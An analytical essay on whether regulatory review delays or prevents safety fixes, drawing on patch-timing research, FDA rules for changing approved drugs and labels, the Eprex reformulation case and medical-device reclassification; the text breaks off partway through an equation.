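# Does the burden of compliance slow safety fixes in regulated industries?

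## What is being asked, and how it could be measured

Governments regulate medicines, medical devices, nuclear plants, aircraft and banks partly because a fault in any of them can harm many people before anyone notices. Some rules require a company to show a regulator that a new drug or airliner is acceptably safe before it can be sold. Others cover the changes that companies go on making to their products for years afterwards. A company often needs a regulator's permission, or extensive supporting paperwork, before it can release a changed version, even when the change would make the product safer.

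Critics of compliance rules argue that they delay safety fixes and sometimes prevent them. Defenders answer that a fix is itself a change to a complicated product, and that fixes sometimes go wrong. Both are sometimes right, so the useful question is how many injuries occur because good fixes are delayed or never made, compared with how many are avoided because reviewers stop bad ones. Lawmakers writing rules for AI systems face the same question, though developers change those systems far more often than operators change nuclear reactors.

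### Burden, change and permission

The compliance burden of a rule is the money, staff time and waiting that it imposes on a firm, apart from the cost of the change itself. If a company that makes hospital infusion pumps replaces a faulty valve, the burden includes the report it writes for the regulator and the months the new valve spends in a warehouse waiting for approval, but not the valve itself or the labour of fitting it.

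Economists often define the burden of compliance more broadly. *Regulatory Compliance Burdens*, a literature review by Cordes, Dudley and Washington (2022), counts the equipment that a rule forces a firm to install as a cost of regulation, alongside paperwork and the cost of delay and uncertainty. Only the paperwork and the delay matter for whether compliance slows fixes. The review also points out that firms would do some of the monitoring and record-keeping without any rule, so total compliance hours overstate the work the rule added.

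A safety-relevant change is a change to a product, process or warning that its maker intends to reduce harm, whether or not it does. The definition includes unsuccessful changes because anyone who counted only the fixes that worked would find that review did nothing but delay them.

Rules differ in how tightly they restrict changes. Under prior approval, a firm must wait for the regulator to agree before making a change. Under notify and proceed, the firm tells the regulator and makes the change at once or after a short fixed wait. Under a pre-agreed change plan, the regulator approves a list of possible changes in advance, and the firm can make them later without a new application. Schools do something similar when parents sign a form in September naming the medicines the nurse may give their child, so the nurse doesn't have to call them each time.

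### Four ways to lose a fix

The pump company's valve shows how the burden of compliance can reduce safety. In the simplest case, review or paperwork delays the good valve's arrival in hospitals. Abandonment is worse, because the company never makes the change. It decides that the application would cost more than it stands to gain, perhaps because the pump is an old model with few sales left.

Avoidance is harder to spot because, on paper, the company has dealt with the problem. It makes a change, but designs it so that it does not trigger review. For example, it might add a line to the manual telling nurses to check the valve, but leave the valve itself unchanged. Diversion occurs when engineers work on the submission instead of reading complaint reports and looking for other defects.

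Advocates of lighter regulation rely heavily on the argument that compliance diverts attention from safety. The Mercatus Center's *How Regulatory Overload Can Make Americans Less Safe* argues that workers who face too many rules concentrate on passing inspections rather than on hazards, and reports that about 95% of Dutch railway workers thought they could not do their jobs if they followed every rule. The argument is plausible, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure comes second-hand from an earlier briefing by the same institute, and a worker who finds the rulebook unworkable has not necessarily missed a hazard.

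### A break-even calculation

A simple model identifies the quantities needed to answer the question for a particular product. A known defect causes h injuries a day, and review of the proposed fix takes T days. The fix is harmful with probability q, and a harmful fix causes B injuries. Review catches a share c of harmful fixes.

Waiting for the review costs h·T injuries. The review prevents, on average, c·q·B. So it reduces injuries when

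c·q·B > h·T

Suppose a defect injures one person a day (h = 1), and its fix has a 5% chance of being harmful (q = 0.05), in which case it would cause 500 injuries (B = 500). If reviewers catch four out of five harmful fixes (c = 0.8), review prevents 0.8 × 0.05 × 500 = 20 injuries on average. Each day of review also allows one more injury from the defect, so review does more good than harm only if it takes less than 20 days.

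The break-even wait depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to two days if the defect injures ten people a day, and rises to 200 days if a bad fix could injure 5,000 people instead of 500. A wait that is far too long for one product can therefore be far too short for another, which is one reason to distrust general statements about whether review is "too slow."

Abandonment changes the sum more than delay does. Suppose the product has 1,000 days of use left and the burden leads firms to abandon 5% of fixes like this one. Every abandoned fix leaves about 1,000 injuries to happen, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000, or about 50 injuries for each fix that somebody proposes. (It is slightly less, since a few of the abandoned fixes would have done harm.) A 20-day wait costs 20. Writing a for the share abandoned and L for the days of use left, the test becomes

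c·q·B > h·T + a·h·L

With these numbers, review fails the test even if the regulator answers on the day the application arrives. It would pass with an instant answer only if it deterred firms from making fewer than 2% of their fixes. An argument that considers only average waiting times could therefore miss the larger effect, which is the fixes that firms are deterred from making.

The model leaves out several factors, which don't all affect the result in the same direction. Interim protections reduce the harm from waiting. If the pump company can warn hospitals immediately, and the warning cuts injuries from one a day to one every five days, the break-even wait rises from 20 days to 100.

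Review also makes firms prepare better. Suppose firms expecting no review would release harmful fixes 10% of the time, and the prospect of review cuts this to 5%. Without review, harmful fixes cause 50 injuries on average. Better preparation lowers that to 25, and reviewers, who miss a fifth of the harmful fixes, lower it to 5. Review then prevents 45 injuries rather than 20, and more than half of that benefit comes from work done before firms apply. A count of rejected applications would leave out that part.

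The value of c also depends on T, because reviewers tend to find obvious faults early and subtle ones late, if at all. In the example, each proposed fix carries an expected 25 injuries from the chance that it is harmful, so one more day of review is worthwhile only if it catches at least another 4% of harmful fixes. Few reviews can keep doing that for long. The model also leaves out the fact that when reviewers catch a harmful fix, the old defect remains and the firm has to start again.

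### When to install a security patch

Computer security researchers have studied a version of this trade-off with security patches, which are software updates that close holes attackers could use to get in. In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) asked how long a system administrator should wait before installing a patch. Installing too early risks a broken patch that crashes the system, and installing too late risks a break-in.

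They wrote the choice as a comparison of two expected costs at time t after the patch comes out. The cost of patching is the probability that the patch is bad, p_fail(t), times the cost of recovering from a bad patch, plus the expense of installing it. The cost of not patching is the probability of a break-in, p_breach(t), times the cost of recovering from one. If installation is nearly free, and recovery from a break-in costs C times as much as recovery from a bad patch, the administrator should install at the earliest time when

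p_fail(t) ≤ C·p_breach(t)

The left side falls over time because other people install the patch and report problems. The right side rises as attackers learn about the hole and share tools for exploiting it.

"Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime" estimated the risk that a patch is faulty from 136 entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, dating from 1999 to 2001. Twenty-four had no patch. Of the other 112 patches, vendors never revised 92 and revised or withdrew 20, or about 18%. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, though one took 500. The paper advised administrators to install patches either 10 or 30 days after release, because the curve of faults discovered over time bends at those points.

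The advice to wait 10 or 30 days is less certain than the algebra behind it. It rests on 20 bad patches, and the paper acknowledges that the bends in the curve could be accidents of a small sample. The paper had no usable general figure for p_breach, so the 10 and 30 days reflect only the risk of a bad patch. "Bad" is also a loose category. The paper counts one Microsoft patch as bad for six months, although it did no harm for the first four and only later clashed with another update. The paper also considers only services that a site has to keep running, which leaves out the option of switching the vulnerable service off until the fix has proved reliable.

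Beattie and colleagues noted in passing that if everyone followed the advice to wait, waiting would become much less effective, because nobody would be trying the patches out. A regulator that holds a fix back from every user has the same problem. With no early adopters to learn from, it has to find any fault by inspection and testing. Beattie and colleagues also listed regulation among the causes of late patching. Their example was US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules that require computers certified for some medical uses to stay in a known configuration.

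Attackers have since become much faster. UT Austin RSOC's *The Patch Window Is Gone*, a 2026 notice from a university security centre, says attackers now exploit vulnerabilities within hours of disclosure rather than days, and warns against weekly patching cycles for critical ones. In the model, h has risen and the tolerable wait has shortened. The risk of a bad fix remains. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects AI to let attackers exploit newly disclosed vulnerabilities very quickly and urges organisations to set a target for patching every affected machine, but it also cautions that careless rollouts cause downtime. It recommends separating critical deployment safeguards from those that survive through inertia. Most arguments about regulatory review are also about which safeguards are critical, but the stakes are higher and the data are worse.

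### Why the data are bad

Abandoned changes are the biggest gap in the records. A firm that drops a fix submits no application, so the regulator has no record of it, and the firm has a strong reason not to document that it knew of a defect and didn't fix it. In cases of avoidance, the file records the small change the firm made but not the larger one it considered.

Most figures on waiting times come from firms that want lighter rules, or from their trade associations. The figures may be accurate, but these firms choose which cases to publish, and they leave out applications that were approved quickly. The word "improvement" also needs care because it is often the seller's description. A firm will call a new version safer even if it is only cheaper to make.

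Memory is also selective. Adam Shostack, who co-wrote the patching study, said on a security mailing list that the team had looked hard for shoddy patches because administrators remember bad patches and forget good ones. The team found that vendors replaced about one in six patches. Similarly, a harmful product that regulators let through makes the news, while most patients who would have done better with an earlier fix never learn that there was one.

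Researchers can study the question in four main ways. Surveys are the cheapest, and almost the only way to learn about fixes that were abandoned, since only the firm knows what it gave up. But respondents know how their answers will be used and may slant them, which is a problem with surveys of banks about their money-laundering detection systems. A description of a particular change, with a date and a reason for dropping it, is stronger evidence than a ticked box saying that regulation "discourages innovation". It also matters which firms answer. Trebbi and Zhang, who studied compliance costs across US businesses, found that the share of spending that goes on regulation peaks in establishments of around 500 employees, so a survey of very large companies could miss those with the heaviest burden.

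Timing records can mislead because a recorded date may not mark the event it appears to mark. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) compares the recorded dates of exploitation and patching for several hundred software vulnerabilities. In 59 cases the patch came later, with a median gap of 7.6 days. This gap is not a reliable measure of how long vendors took to respond to an attack, because for 50 of the 59 the "exploitation" date was the day a catalogue listed the vulnerability, and the "patch" was often a downstream one, issued by someone further along the supply chain. Regulatory files have the same problem. The time from application to decision leaves out the months a firm spent preparing the application, and it may include months when the regulator was waiting for the firm.

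Before-and-after studies compare outcomes on either side of a change in the law. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, meant to speed up the FDA's review of new drugs. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) reports that 26.7% of drugs approved after the act later received a new black-box warning (a prominent warning about serious risks) or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Hasty review could explain the difference, but so could a different mix of drugs, or doctors and regulators getting better at noticing side effects.

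Natural experiments deal with some of this by using products that got lighter or quicker review for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. The 1992 act set deadlines for the FDA, and approvals clustered just before them. According to the Harvard News Office (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were two to three times as likely to later leave the market for safety reasons as those approved in the months after it. Other researchers have since challenged how robust that result is.

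Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found a similar pattern unrelated to statutory deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.64% of all drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at month-ends and before national holidays, such as the Lunar New Year in Asia and Thanksgiving in the United States. Drugs approved during these surges later had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The December drugs were no more chemically novel than others, and the pattern held after controls for the disease, the size of the market and priority status, which counts against the explanation that regulators leave difficult cases until last.

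This is about the best evidence we can expect on c. It suggests that careful review catches problems that hurried review misses, but it doesn't show that slower review is better overall. Cohen and colleagues called the net effect on welfare unclear because they could not observe the benefit to patients who got a drug sooner. They also studied new drugs, whereas a fix replaces something that is already hurting people. Regulators have sometimes moved whole types of medical device into a lighter class of review, which allows another comparison of this kind.

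### What the railways can and cannot show

Another approach is to measure how heavily a whole industry was regulated each year and see whether accidents rose or fell. The most common example is American freight railways. In 1980 the Staggers Rail Act removed most government control over railway prices and made it easier to close unprofitable lines. Accidents on the largest railways and their predecessors fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, while the amount of freight they carried doubled.

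In *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* (2016), the economists Ellig and McLaughlin credited the Staggers Act with about 89% of the fall in the accident rate. They argue that price controls had left railways too poor to maintain their track, and that other economic rules had forced them to shunt wagons between trains more than necessary, which is dangerous. In their account, railways invested more and did less shunting once the Act freed them from these rules.

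The study is evidence about economic regulation, although readers sometimes take it to show that lighter regulation in general makes industries safer. The rules removed in 1980 covered prices and routes. Safety regulation kept growing, and by Ellig and McLaughlin's index it more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2013. They found that additional safety rules had no detectable effect on accidents after 1980, although before then more safety rules had gone with fewer accidents. That finding concerns the amount of safety regulation and does not show whether a railway with a better brake had to wait for permission to fit it.

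The index could not have detected that, because it counts words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" in federal regulations and weights them by how likely each part of the code is to apply to railways. A rule requiring prior approval for every change to a signalling system can score the same as one requiring a sign on a door. Cordes and colleagues call measures of this type blunt, and less useful for distinguishing one kind of regulatory cost from another.

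There is also little data from before 1980. McLaughlin (2022) attached the full paper to *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties*, a comment letter opposing a proposed rule. The paper has 40 data points with regulation figures from before the Staggers Act and 234 from after it. The 40 cover eight railways over five years, and all eight share the same index value in any given year, so the study's evidence on safety rules before deregulation rests on five yearly values at most. When Ellig and McLaughlin moved the assumed start of the act's effect by a year or two, the results for the regulation indices lost significance or changed sign. They took this as a sign that the effect did begin in 1981, but it could equally mean that the estimates for safety rules are fragile.

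Other studies of the same deregulation reached more modest conclusions. Clarke and Loeb (2005) found that deregulation had not contributed to railway deaths, and that spending on safety reduced them. Savage (2004) found that railway workers' injuries fell notably once the industry's finances recovered, and contrasted this with trucking and aviation, which Congress deregulated at around the same time.

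*The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, a 2026 essay by one of the study's authors, cites the study against a bill that would require two-person crews and more inspections. It argues that railways would have to spend money on these mandates that could otherwise go to track and fault detectors. This argument, which is about diverting capital rather than staff time, may be right. The essay supports it with simulations in which 5% more regulatory restrictions raise railways' unit costs by 2.3%, but the argument still needs evidence that higher costs lead to more accidents.

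## Changing how an approved drug is made or labelled

Railway statistics cover accidents and rules but not individual fixes. Changes to medicines are better documented, because companies must report almost every change they make to an approved drug or its label. Companies make many such changes over the decades a drug can stay on sale. They may move production to another factory, switch suppliers, adopt a more sensitive test for impurities, or learn of a side effect too rare for the original trials to detect.

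### Four tiers of manufacturing change

The FDA grades manufacturing changes by how much they might affect the drug's quality, and how long the company waits depends on the grade. RAPS (2021), the news service of a professional body for regulatory staff, describes one tier for major changes, two for moderate ones and one for minor ones.

| How the company files | Size of change | When it may sell the changed drug |
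|---|---|---|
| Prior approval supplement | Major | After the FDA approves the change |
| 30-day notice | Moderate | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless the agency objects |
| Immediate notice | Moderate | As soon as the FDA receives the notice |
| Annual report | Minor | At once, with a description in the next yearly report |

Both notices are forms of notify and proceed. According to the FDA's *Recommendations on Scale-Up and Postapproval Changes Guidances for Industry; Request for Comments* (2026), the agency developed the grading in the 1990s so that companies would not have to seek approval for changes unlikely to affect a drug's safety or effectiveness. Congress wrote the approach into law in 1997, and the detailed rule took effect in 2004.

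The grade depends mainly on what a change might do to the drug, so a company that wants to make its product safer can face the same wait as one that wants to save money. *Breaking Through Obstacles to Improve Drug Manufacturing* (Shanley, 2017) gives an example from Maik Jornitz, chief executive of the clean-room builder G-CON. Some factories fill vials on a line separated from the rest of the room by curtains. Replacing the curtains with an isolator, a sealed enclosure that keeps people and microbes away from the drug, brings regulatory scrutiny even when the isolator gives better protection.

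Whether a change needs prior approval also depends on the type of drug. BioSpace's *AbbVie, Amgen, Lilly Lead Calls for FDA To Update Post-Approval Change Rules* explains that a company moving production of an ordinary tablet to another site can often notify the FDA and proceed, because the agency has published detailed guidance for tablets. That guidance does not cover sterile injections, and many site changes for those need prior approval, which can take months. The extra caution is partly justified, because a contaminated injection bypasses most of the body's defences. But it also means that companies often wait longest to move the products that would benefit most from a cleaner factory.

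### One change, many regulators

An FDA decision applies only in the United States. A company that sells the same drug in 80 countries may have to file the same change with 80 regulators, each with its own forms, data requirements and queue. Until all of them approve it, the company has to make the old version for some markets and the new version for others.

Harris, Vanhooren and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Postapproval CMC Change Timelines*, used Pfizer's records to measure how long countries take to approve changes to a drug's chemistry, manufacturing and controls (CMC). For each change, they measured the time from its first approval in any country to its approval in each of the other countries affected. A few approvals took far longer than the rest and would have distorted an average, so they calculated how long it took in each country for a change to have a 50% and a 90%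 chance of approval.

Pfizer's records for 2016 to 2020 listed over 5,900 changes and 20,000 national submissions. Harris and colleagues kept only the changes that went through the most demanding review, left out those confined to one region, and dropped countries that had approved fewer than ten changes. That left over 790 changes, over 3,575 submissions and 97 countries.

In 63% of those countries, it took at least 24 months from the first approval anywhere for a change to reach a 90% chance of approval. In 15%, it took at least 36 months. Kuwait was among the slowest, taking 24 months to reach a 50% chance and 43 months to reach 90%. Reaching 90% took about 16 months in North America and 39 in Africa and the Middle East. The typical wait was shorter, with a change reaching a 50% chance of approval within two years in 94 of the 97 countries. The slowest countries cause the trouble, because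 a factory can't retire the old version until they have all answered.

Some causes of delay have little to do with how carefully regulators review a change. The United States and the European Union ask for up to six months of stability data, which show how well a drug keeps in storage, while some countries ask for more than twelve months. Brazil and South Africa do not accept another change while they are reviewing an earlier one. Pfizer's local staff reported that Armenia waits for Russia to approve a change, and that Russia can require a sample based on approval by the EU or another country. In some countries, including Malaysia and Vietnam, adding a factory for the active ingredient can require a whole new application for the drug, while the United States and the EU may accept a notification.

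Kuwait's 43 months includes time the company spent gathering extra data, waiting for another country's decision or getting ready to file, as well as the regulator's own review. All the records come from Pfizer, and Harris and colleagues expect other companies' figures to differ. They also studied only the most heavily reviewed changes, which are a minority. Some of the national figures are based on few approvals. Botswana's 51 months, the longest in the study, comes from 14, so one or two slow files could account for it. The figures are also biased towards shorter times, because the study counts only changes that countries eventually approved and leaves out any that were still pending or that Pfizer never filed.

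A larger limitation is that the study did not measure patient outcomes. It reports the length of the wait (T in the break-even model) but not the number of injuries per day of waiting (h). For many of these changes, h is probably close to zero. Patients in Kuwait continue to receive a drug made by a method their regulator has already accepted, and moving a packaging line does not make the drug safer. Waiting does harm when the old process is hazardous or when managing several versions of a drug leads to a shortage.

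### Eighty-three batches in 55 versions

Shortages are the more plausible cause of harm. Anders Vinther, then chief quality officer at Sanofi, told Shanley that the company had once made 83 batches of a vaccine in 55 versions in one year, because it made improvements faster than countries approved them. If a country suddenly needs more vaccine, the maker may have sold out of the only version that country allows. Vinther said countries usually then hurry to approve another version, but this can leave the company short of stock for that version's intended recipients.

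Melissa Seymour of the drug company Biogen said it had a faster and better laboratory method for analysing its drugs but was still using the old one, because getting every regulator to approve the new one could take years. Biogen had also gone back to older manufacturing processes at times, to make enough stock for countries that had not yet approved the newer ones. Seymour and Vinther were in a position to know and gave specific accounts, but their companies want lighter rules, and neither described a patient who came to harm.

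Vinther also said that about 80% of the industry's regulatory staff spend most of their time on changes to approved drugs. This is weaker evidence of diversion than it looks, because filing applications is those staff's job. The figure doesn't show whether engineers and safety scientists lose time to the same work. James Agalloco, a consultant to the industry, was less sympathetic to the companies. He told Shanley that they had financial reasons to adopt new technology, and that those that adopted none of it were making excuses.

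In an industry survey of vaccine makers, regulators eventually approved more than 99% of changes, and Vinther also asked whether better risk assessment could cut the number of filings by 50–70%. But reviews can be useful even when regulators refuse very few changes. Companies may prepare more carefully when they expect a review, and reviewers may get a company to correct its plan before they approve it, which doesn't count as a refusal. The few refusals could also prevent a lot of harm. For example, if one change in 200 would injure 200 people, and reviewers always refused that change and approved the rest, they would approve 99.5% of applications and still prevent an average of one injury per application.

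### A safety change that went wrong

A real case came close to that number of injuries. Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, a manufactured version of the hormone that prompts bone marrow to produce red blood cells. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States, largely to kidney patients with anaemia. It originally contained albumin, a protein from human blood, as a stabiliser. In 1998 the company replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a synthetic ingredient, and glycine. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation*, a case report, attributes the switch to fear that albumin could transmit Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, so the new formula was a safety-relevant change.

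Some patients then developed antibodies that attacked both the drug and their own hormone. Their marrow nearly stopped making red cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they needed blood transfusions. Reports between January 1998 and April 2004 included 175 cases with Eprex, 11 with a rival product called Neorecormon, and 5 with Epogen, the American version of epoetin alfa. According to Northwestern University's *System Helps Curb Severe Anemia* (2004), 92% of these 191 cases involved dialysis patients who received Eprex by injection under the skin. Counts vary a little with the dates and definitions, and *Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities* gives 206 patients between 1999 and 2002.

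The timing and the contrast with other brands point to the reformulation as the likely cause, but researchers disagreed about the mechanism. One theory was that the drug was less stable in polysorbate and formed clumps that provoked the immune system. Another was that the new formula drew chemicals out of the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers, and that these chemicals provoked the reaction. Patients whose syringes had uncoated stoppers developed the condition at about 17 times the rate of patients whose stoppers had a protective coating. That supports the second theory, although the confidence interval ran from about 3 to more than 700 because the comparison group had so few cases. "Trace Levels of Innate Immune Response Modulating Impurities", published in 2010, still described the precise combination of causes as unresolved.

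The recovery doesn't settle the matter either, because several remedies overlapped. According to *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease*, European authorities advised in 2002 against injecting Eprex under the skin of kidney patients. The manufacturer also put coated stoppers in its syringes, and hospitals and patients took more care over storage and handling. BioCentury's *PRCA rates declining* (2004) reports that the worldwide PRCA rate had fallen 83% since its peak in 2001, and credits the fall to procedures for storage, handling and administration.

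The Eprex case is good evidence that a well-meant change to a medicine can injure people in ways its designers did not foresee. It is much weaker evidence that requiring prior approval prevents such injuries, because European regulators already controlled changes of this kind in 1998 and the new formula still reached patients.

Testing before release would have had little chance of catching the problem. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives estimates of up to 4.5 cases per 10,000 patient-years among kidney patients on Eprex. At that rate, trials that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have an average of 0.45 cases, and nearly two-thirds of them would have none. A one-year trial would need about 6,700 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. In the model's terms, B was large and c was small.

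The problem came to light because large numbers of people used the drug and doctors reported what they saw. This gives the slow, country-by-country system an accidental advantage. Patients in a country that approves a change three years late are protected by the experience of those who got it first. A 43-month lag after the 1998 switch would have ended around the time of the European warning. But the lag delays good changes as long as bad ones. A planned release in a few countries, with close monitoring, could provide most of the same protection in less time.

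### Attempts to lighten the rules

The main international attempt to shorten the wait is a guideline called Q12, which the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body of regulators and drug companies, completed in 2019. It gives companies two main tools. The first is a list of "established conditions", the details of a manufacturing process that a company may not change without telling the regulator. Everything off the list becomes the company's own business. The second is a pre-agreed change plan, in which the regulator accepts in advance the tests that will show a future change to be acceptable. (Regulators of AI medical devices have since adopted a similar idea.)

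Both tools depend on acceptance by national regulators, which has been slow. BioPharm International (2025) found that only three ICH countries had fully implemented Q12 six years after its completion. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, described a survey in which companies had been slow to adopt established conditions but had made good use of pre-agreed plans.

Regulators could also rely on each other's work. *Unleashing the Power of Reliance for Post-Approval Changes* (Mangia, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot by the drug company Roche in which 48 national regulators could base their decisions on the European Medicines Agency's approval of a change. ICMRA (2025), a coalition of medicines regulators, has reported on a pilot of joint assessments. Reliance would cut the duplicated work that Harris and colleagues complained of. It would also make approvals less staggered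 across countries. That staggering is accidental, but it limits the damage from a change like the one to Eprex, so monitoring after release would become more important.

In 2025 the FDA proposed PreCheck, a programme to help companies open new drug factories in the United States. At the agency's public meeting about it that September, drugmakers asked for looser rules on changes to approved products. BioSpace reports that Amgen wanted the agency to stop treating all biologics (drugs made from living cells) as equally risky, since manufacturers now understand some types, such as monoclonal antibodies, very well. A senior executive at Eli Lilly called the existing requirements "extremely restrictive". The trade association for generic drugmakers wanted quicker transfers between factories in good standing with regulators.

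These requests were mostly about moving production to America. That could make supplies more secure, but it does not in itself make a drug safer, so the complaints are only indirect evidence about safety fixes.

The FDA has so far responded by asking for comments on whether to update its guidance on manufacturing changes, most of which dates from 1995 to 1997. It asked in March 2026 and reopened the comment period in June (FDA, 2026). Its PreCheck pilot accepts only new factories, not existing plants or extensions to them (Richardson, 2026, *Who Qualifies for the New FDA PreCheck Pilot Program?*).

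The replies were less hostile than the complaints about PreCheck might suggest. *Pharma groups say SUPAC guidelines should be updated, better aligned with ICH* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the generic makers' association called the SUPAC guidance a "confusing patchwork" but credited it with reducing the number of changes that need approval. The main association of brand-name companies urged the FDA to keep grading changes by risk, and neither association asked for an end to review.

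Little has changed yet for a company with a fix to make. The FDA's summer 2026 list of its actions to support domestic manufacturing includes revised inspection programmes and the seven companies in the PreCheck pilot, but no new rule on changes to approved drugs. In August the agency published its proposed performance goals for 2028 to 2032, and Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the goals for reviewing manufacturing changes are the same as before. FDA minutes of talks with industry describe one modest extension, which would open a programme of early discussions about factories to some applications for facility changes, though not to all manufacturing changes.

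### Who may strengthen a warning

A warning costs little to print, and a company can withdraw one far more easily than it can undo a reformulation. US rules reflect this difference, at least for brand-name drugs. Most substantive label changes need the FDA's prior approval, but since 1965 the agency has let companies add or strengthen certain warnings as soon as they file the change, and seek approval afterwards. The FDA set out the details in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, in November 2013. The company must have new information and enough evidence that the drug causes the problem. The FDA then reviews the new wording and can reject it.

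The summary that opens newer labels, called "Highlights", is an exception. It contains the information doctors most need, including the most serious warnings. Companies generally need prior approval to change it, unless the FDA asks for the change or waives the requirement. This makes the most visible part of the label the hardest to update quickly. In 2013 the FDA called the requirement "an unnecessary impediment" and proposed to remove it.

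Generic drug makers have much less freedom. A generic must carry essentially the same label as its reference drug, usually the original brand-name product. A generic company that discovers a new danger is supposed to send its evidence to the FDA, which decides whether every version of the drug should carry a new warning. The company can use the quick route to copy a change the FDA has approved for the brand, or to make one the agency requests, but not to add a warning on its own initiative.

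Lawsuits by injured patients brought this issue to the Supreme Court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court let a patient sue a brand-name company for an inadequate warning, because the company could have strengthened the label without waiting for permission. *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) concerned two women who had taken generic metoclopramide, a drug for stomach problems, for several years. Both developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements that can be permanent. They argued that the manufacturers should have given a stronger warning, but the court ruled against them because federal law did not allow the generic companies to change the label themselves. After the two decisions, a patient harmed by a poorly labelled drug could usually sue if the pharmacist had supplied the brand-name version, but not if it was the generic.

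The FDA saw a safety problem in this as well as an unfairness. Companies that cannot lose a lawsuit over a weak warning have less reason to look hard for evidence that it is weak. By 2013 generics made up about 80% of the drugs dispensed in the United States, and about 94% where a generic version existed. Serious warnings also tend to arrive late in a drug's life. In a study of safety-related label changes made in 2010, the Federal Register notice reported, the median drug had been on the market for 11 years. The median was 10 years for boxed warnings and 13 for contraindications, which tell doctors when not to use a drug at all. By then generics have often taken most of the market. (These figures give the age of the drugs, and not how long a warning took to appear once there was evidence for it.)

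The FDA therefore proposed in November 2013 to let generic companies use the same quick route as brand-name ones. A generic maker could have changed its label as soon as it filed the change with the FDA, as long as it sent its evidence to the brand-name company at the same time. The FDA would have posted the proposed wording on a public web page while it decided. Once it approved new wording for the brand-name drug, every generic company would have had 30 days to file matching changes.

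Critics objected that several versions of the same drug could carry different warnings at once. Doctors usually don't know which company's generic a pharmacist will supply, and they are unlikely to compare labels. A generic maker may also hold only a small part of the evidence about a drug, while the brand-name company has the original trials and usually long experience of the drug in use. The proposal's web page and duty to share evidence were meant to address both problems, but could not remove them. Companies might also add doubtful warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a long list of these makes the important warnings easier to miss.

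The dispute over cost was mainly about lawsuits. The FDA put the net cost to society at between $4,237 and $25,852 a year, a low estimate because it covered only preparing and reviewing the extra label changes. Generic drug makers were more worried about becoming liable for inadequate warnings, which they said would raise prices and drive some products off the market. The FDA did not quantify the health benefits, so nobody could compare the injuries that faster warnings might prevent with the harm from more expensive or scarcer drugs.

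The FDA withdrew the proposal in December 2018. Generic companies still have to follow the reference label, and the restriction on changing the Highlights also remained in place.

The arrangement works worst when the brand-name drug is no longer on sale. Brand-name companies sometimes stop selling a drug once generics arrive, according to the 2013 Federal Register notice. A company that does so can keep its approval, in which case it must still keep the label accurate. But it has little reason to search for new side effects in a drug it no longer sells, and the generic makers cannot change the label on their own if they find any.

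That leaves the FDA to start the process itself. Since 2007 it has had the power to order companies to add safety information, and in 2020 Congress gave it another way to update the labels of some older generics whose original brand-name version is no longer sold. *Safety label guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the agency published draft guidance on safety orders in September 2025, and that companies and patient groups asked it to explain more clearly how it decides when to issue one. An order can correct every version of a drug at the same time, which avoids the confusion that critics of the 2013 proposal feared. But the FDA has to notice the danger first, and the first people to see the evidence about an old generic may work for a company that has no power to change the label and faces little risk if it stays the same.

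## What happened when medical devices were moved to lighter review

The FDA withdrew its plan for generic drug labels before anyone could see whether faster warnings would have prevented injuries. Medical devices offer a better test, because the agency has moved some types to lighter review while leaving similar types where they were. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compares what happened to the two groups, and is the closest thing available to a causal test of whether review holds back better products and whether it prevents harm.

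### The three classes

The FDA sorts devices into more than 5,000 types and assigns each type to a class by risk. Class I covers low-risk devices such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers need only register their factories. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, including infusion pumps like the one with the faulty valve. Their makers usually have to file an application, called a 510(k), showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, such as coronary stents, and generally requires clinical trials.

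Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II replaces the trials with a comparison to an existing product. The moves from Class II to Class I that Rogers studied removed the application, but manufacturers still had to report deaths and serious injuries.

Lighter review can save companies a lot of money. The average cost of dealing with the FDA was $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II device, according to a survey of 204 mostly early-stage companies that Rogers cites. The Class II process also delayed sales by ten months. The companies supplied these figures themselves, and young companies probably find the process harder than experienced ones do.

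### How the comparison works

Between 1980 and 2015, the FDA moved 12 types of device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, after companies had taken at least one device of each type through full approval. These types include soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion implants. Rogers's main analysis excludes moves that companies petitioned for, because a company may petition around the time it has a new product ready. Most moves from Class II to Class I came in two batches, in 1996 and 1998, and covered products such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing.

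The timing of a reclassification matters because a technical breakthrough could cause both the reclassification and a burst of new products. Rogers argues that the timing was close to accidental. For example, the FDA took about ten years to reclassify soft contact lenses because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential applications.

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the reclassified devices. If patents for a reclassified device rise by 15 a year and patents for similar devices rise by 5, the estimated effect is 10. Rogers estimates

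Y = γ(device) + γ(year) + β·D + ε

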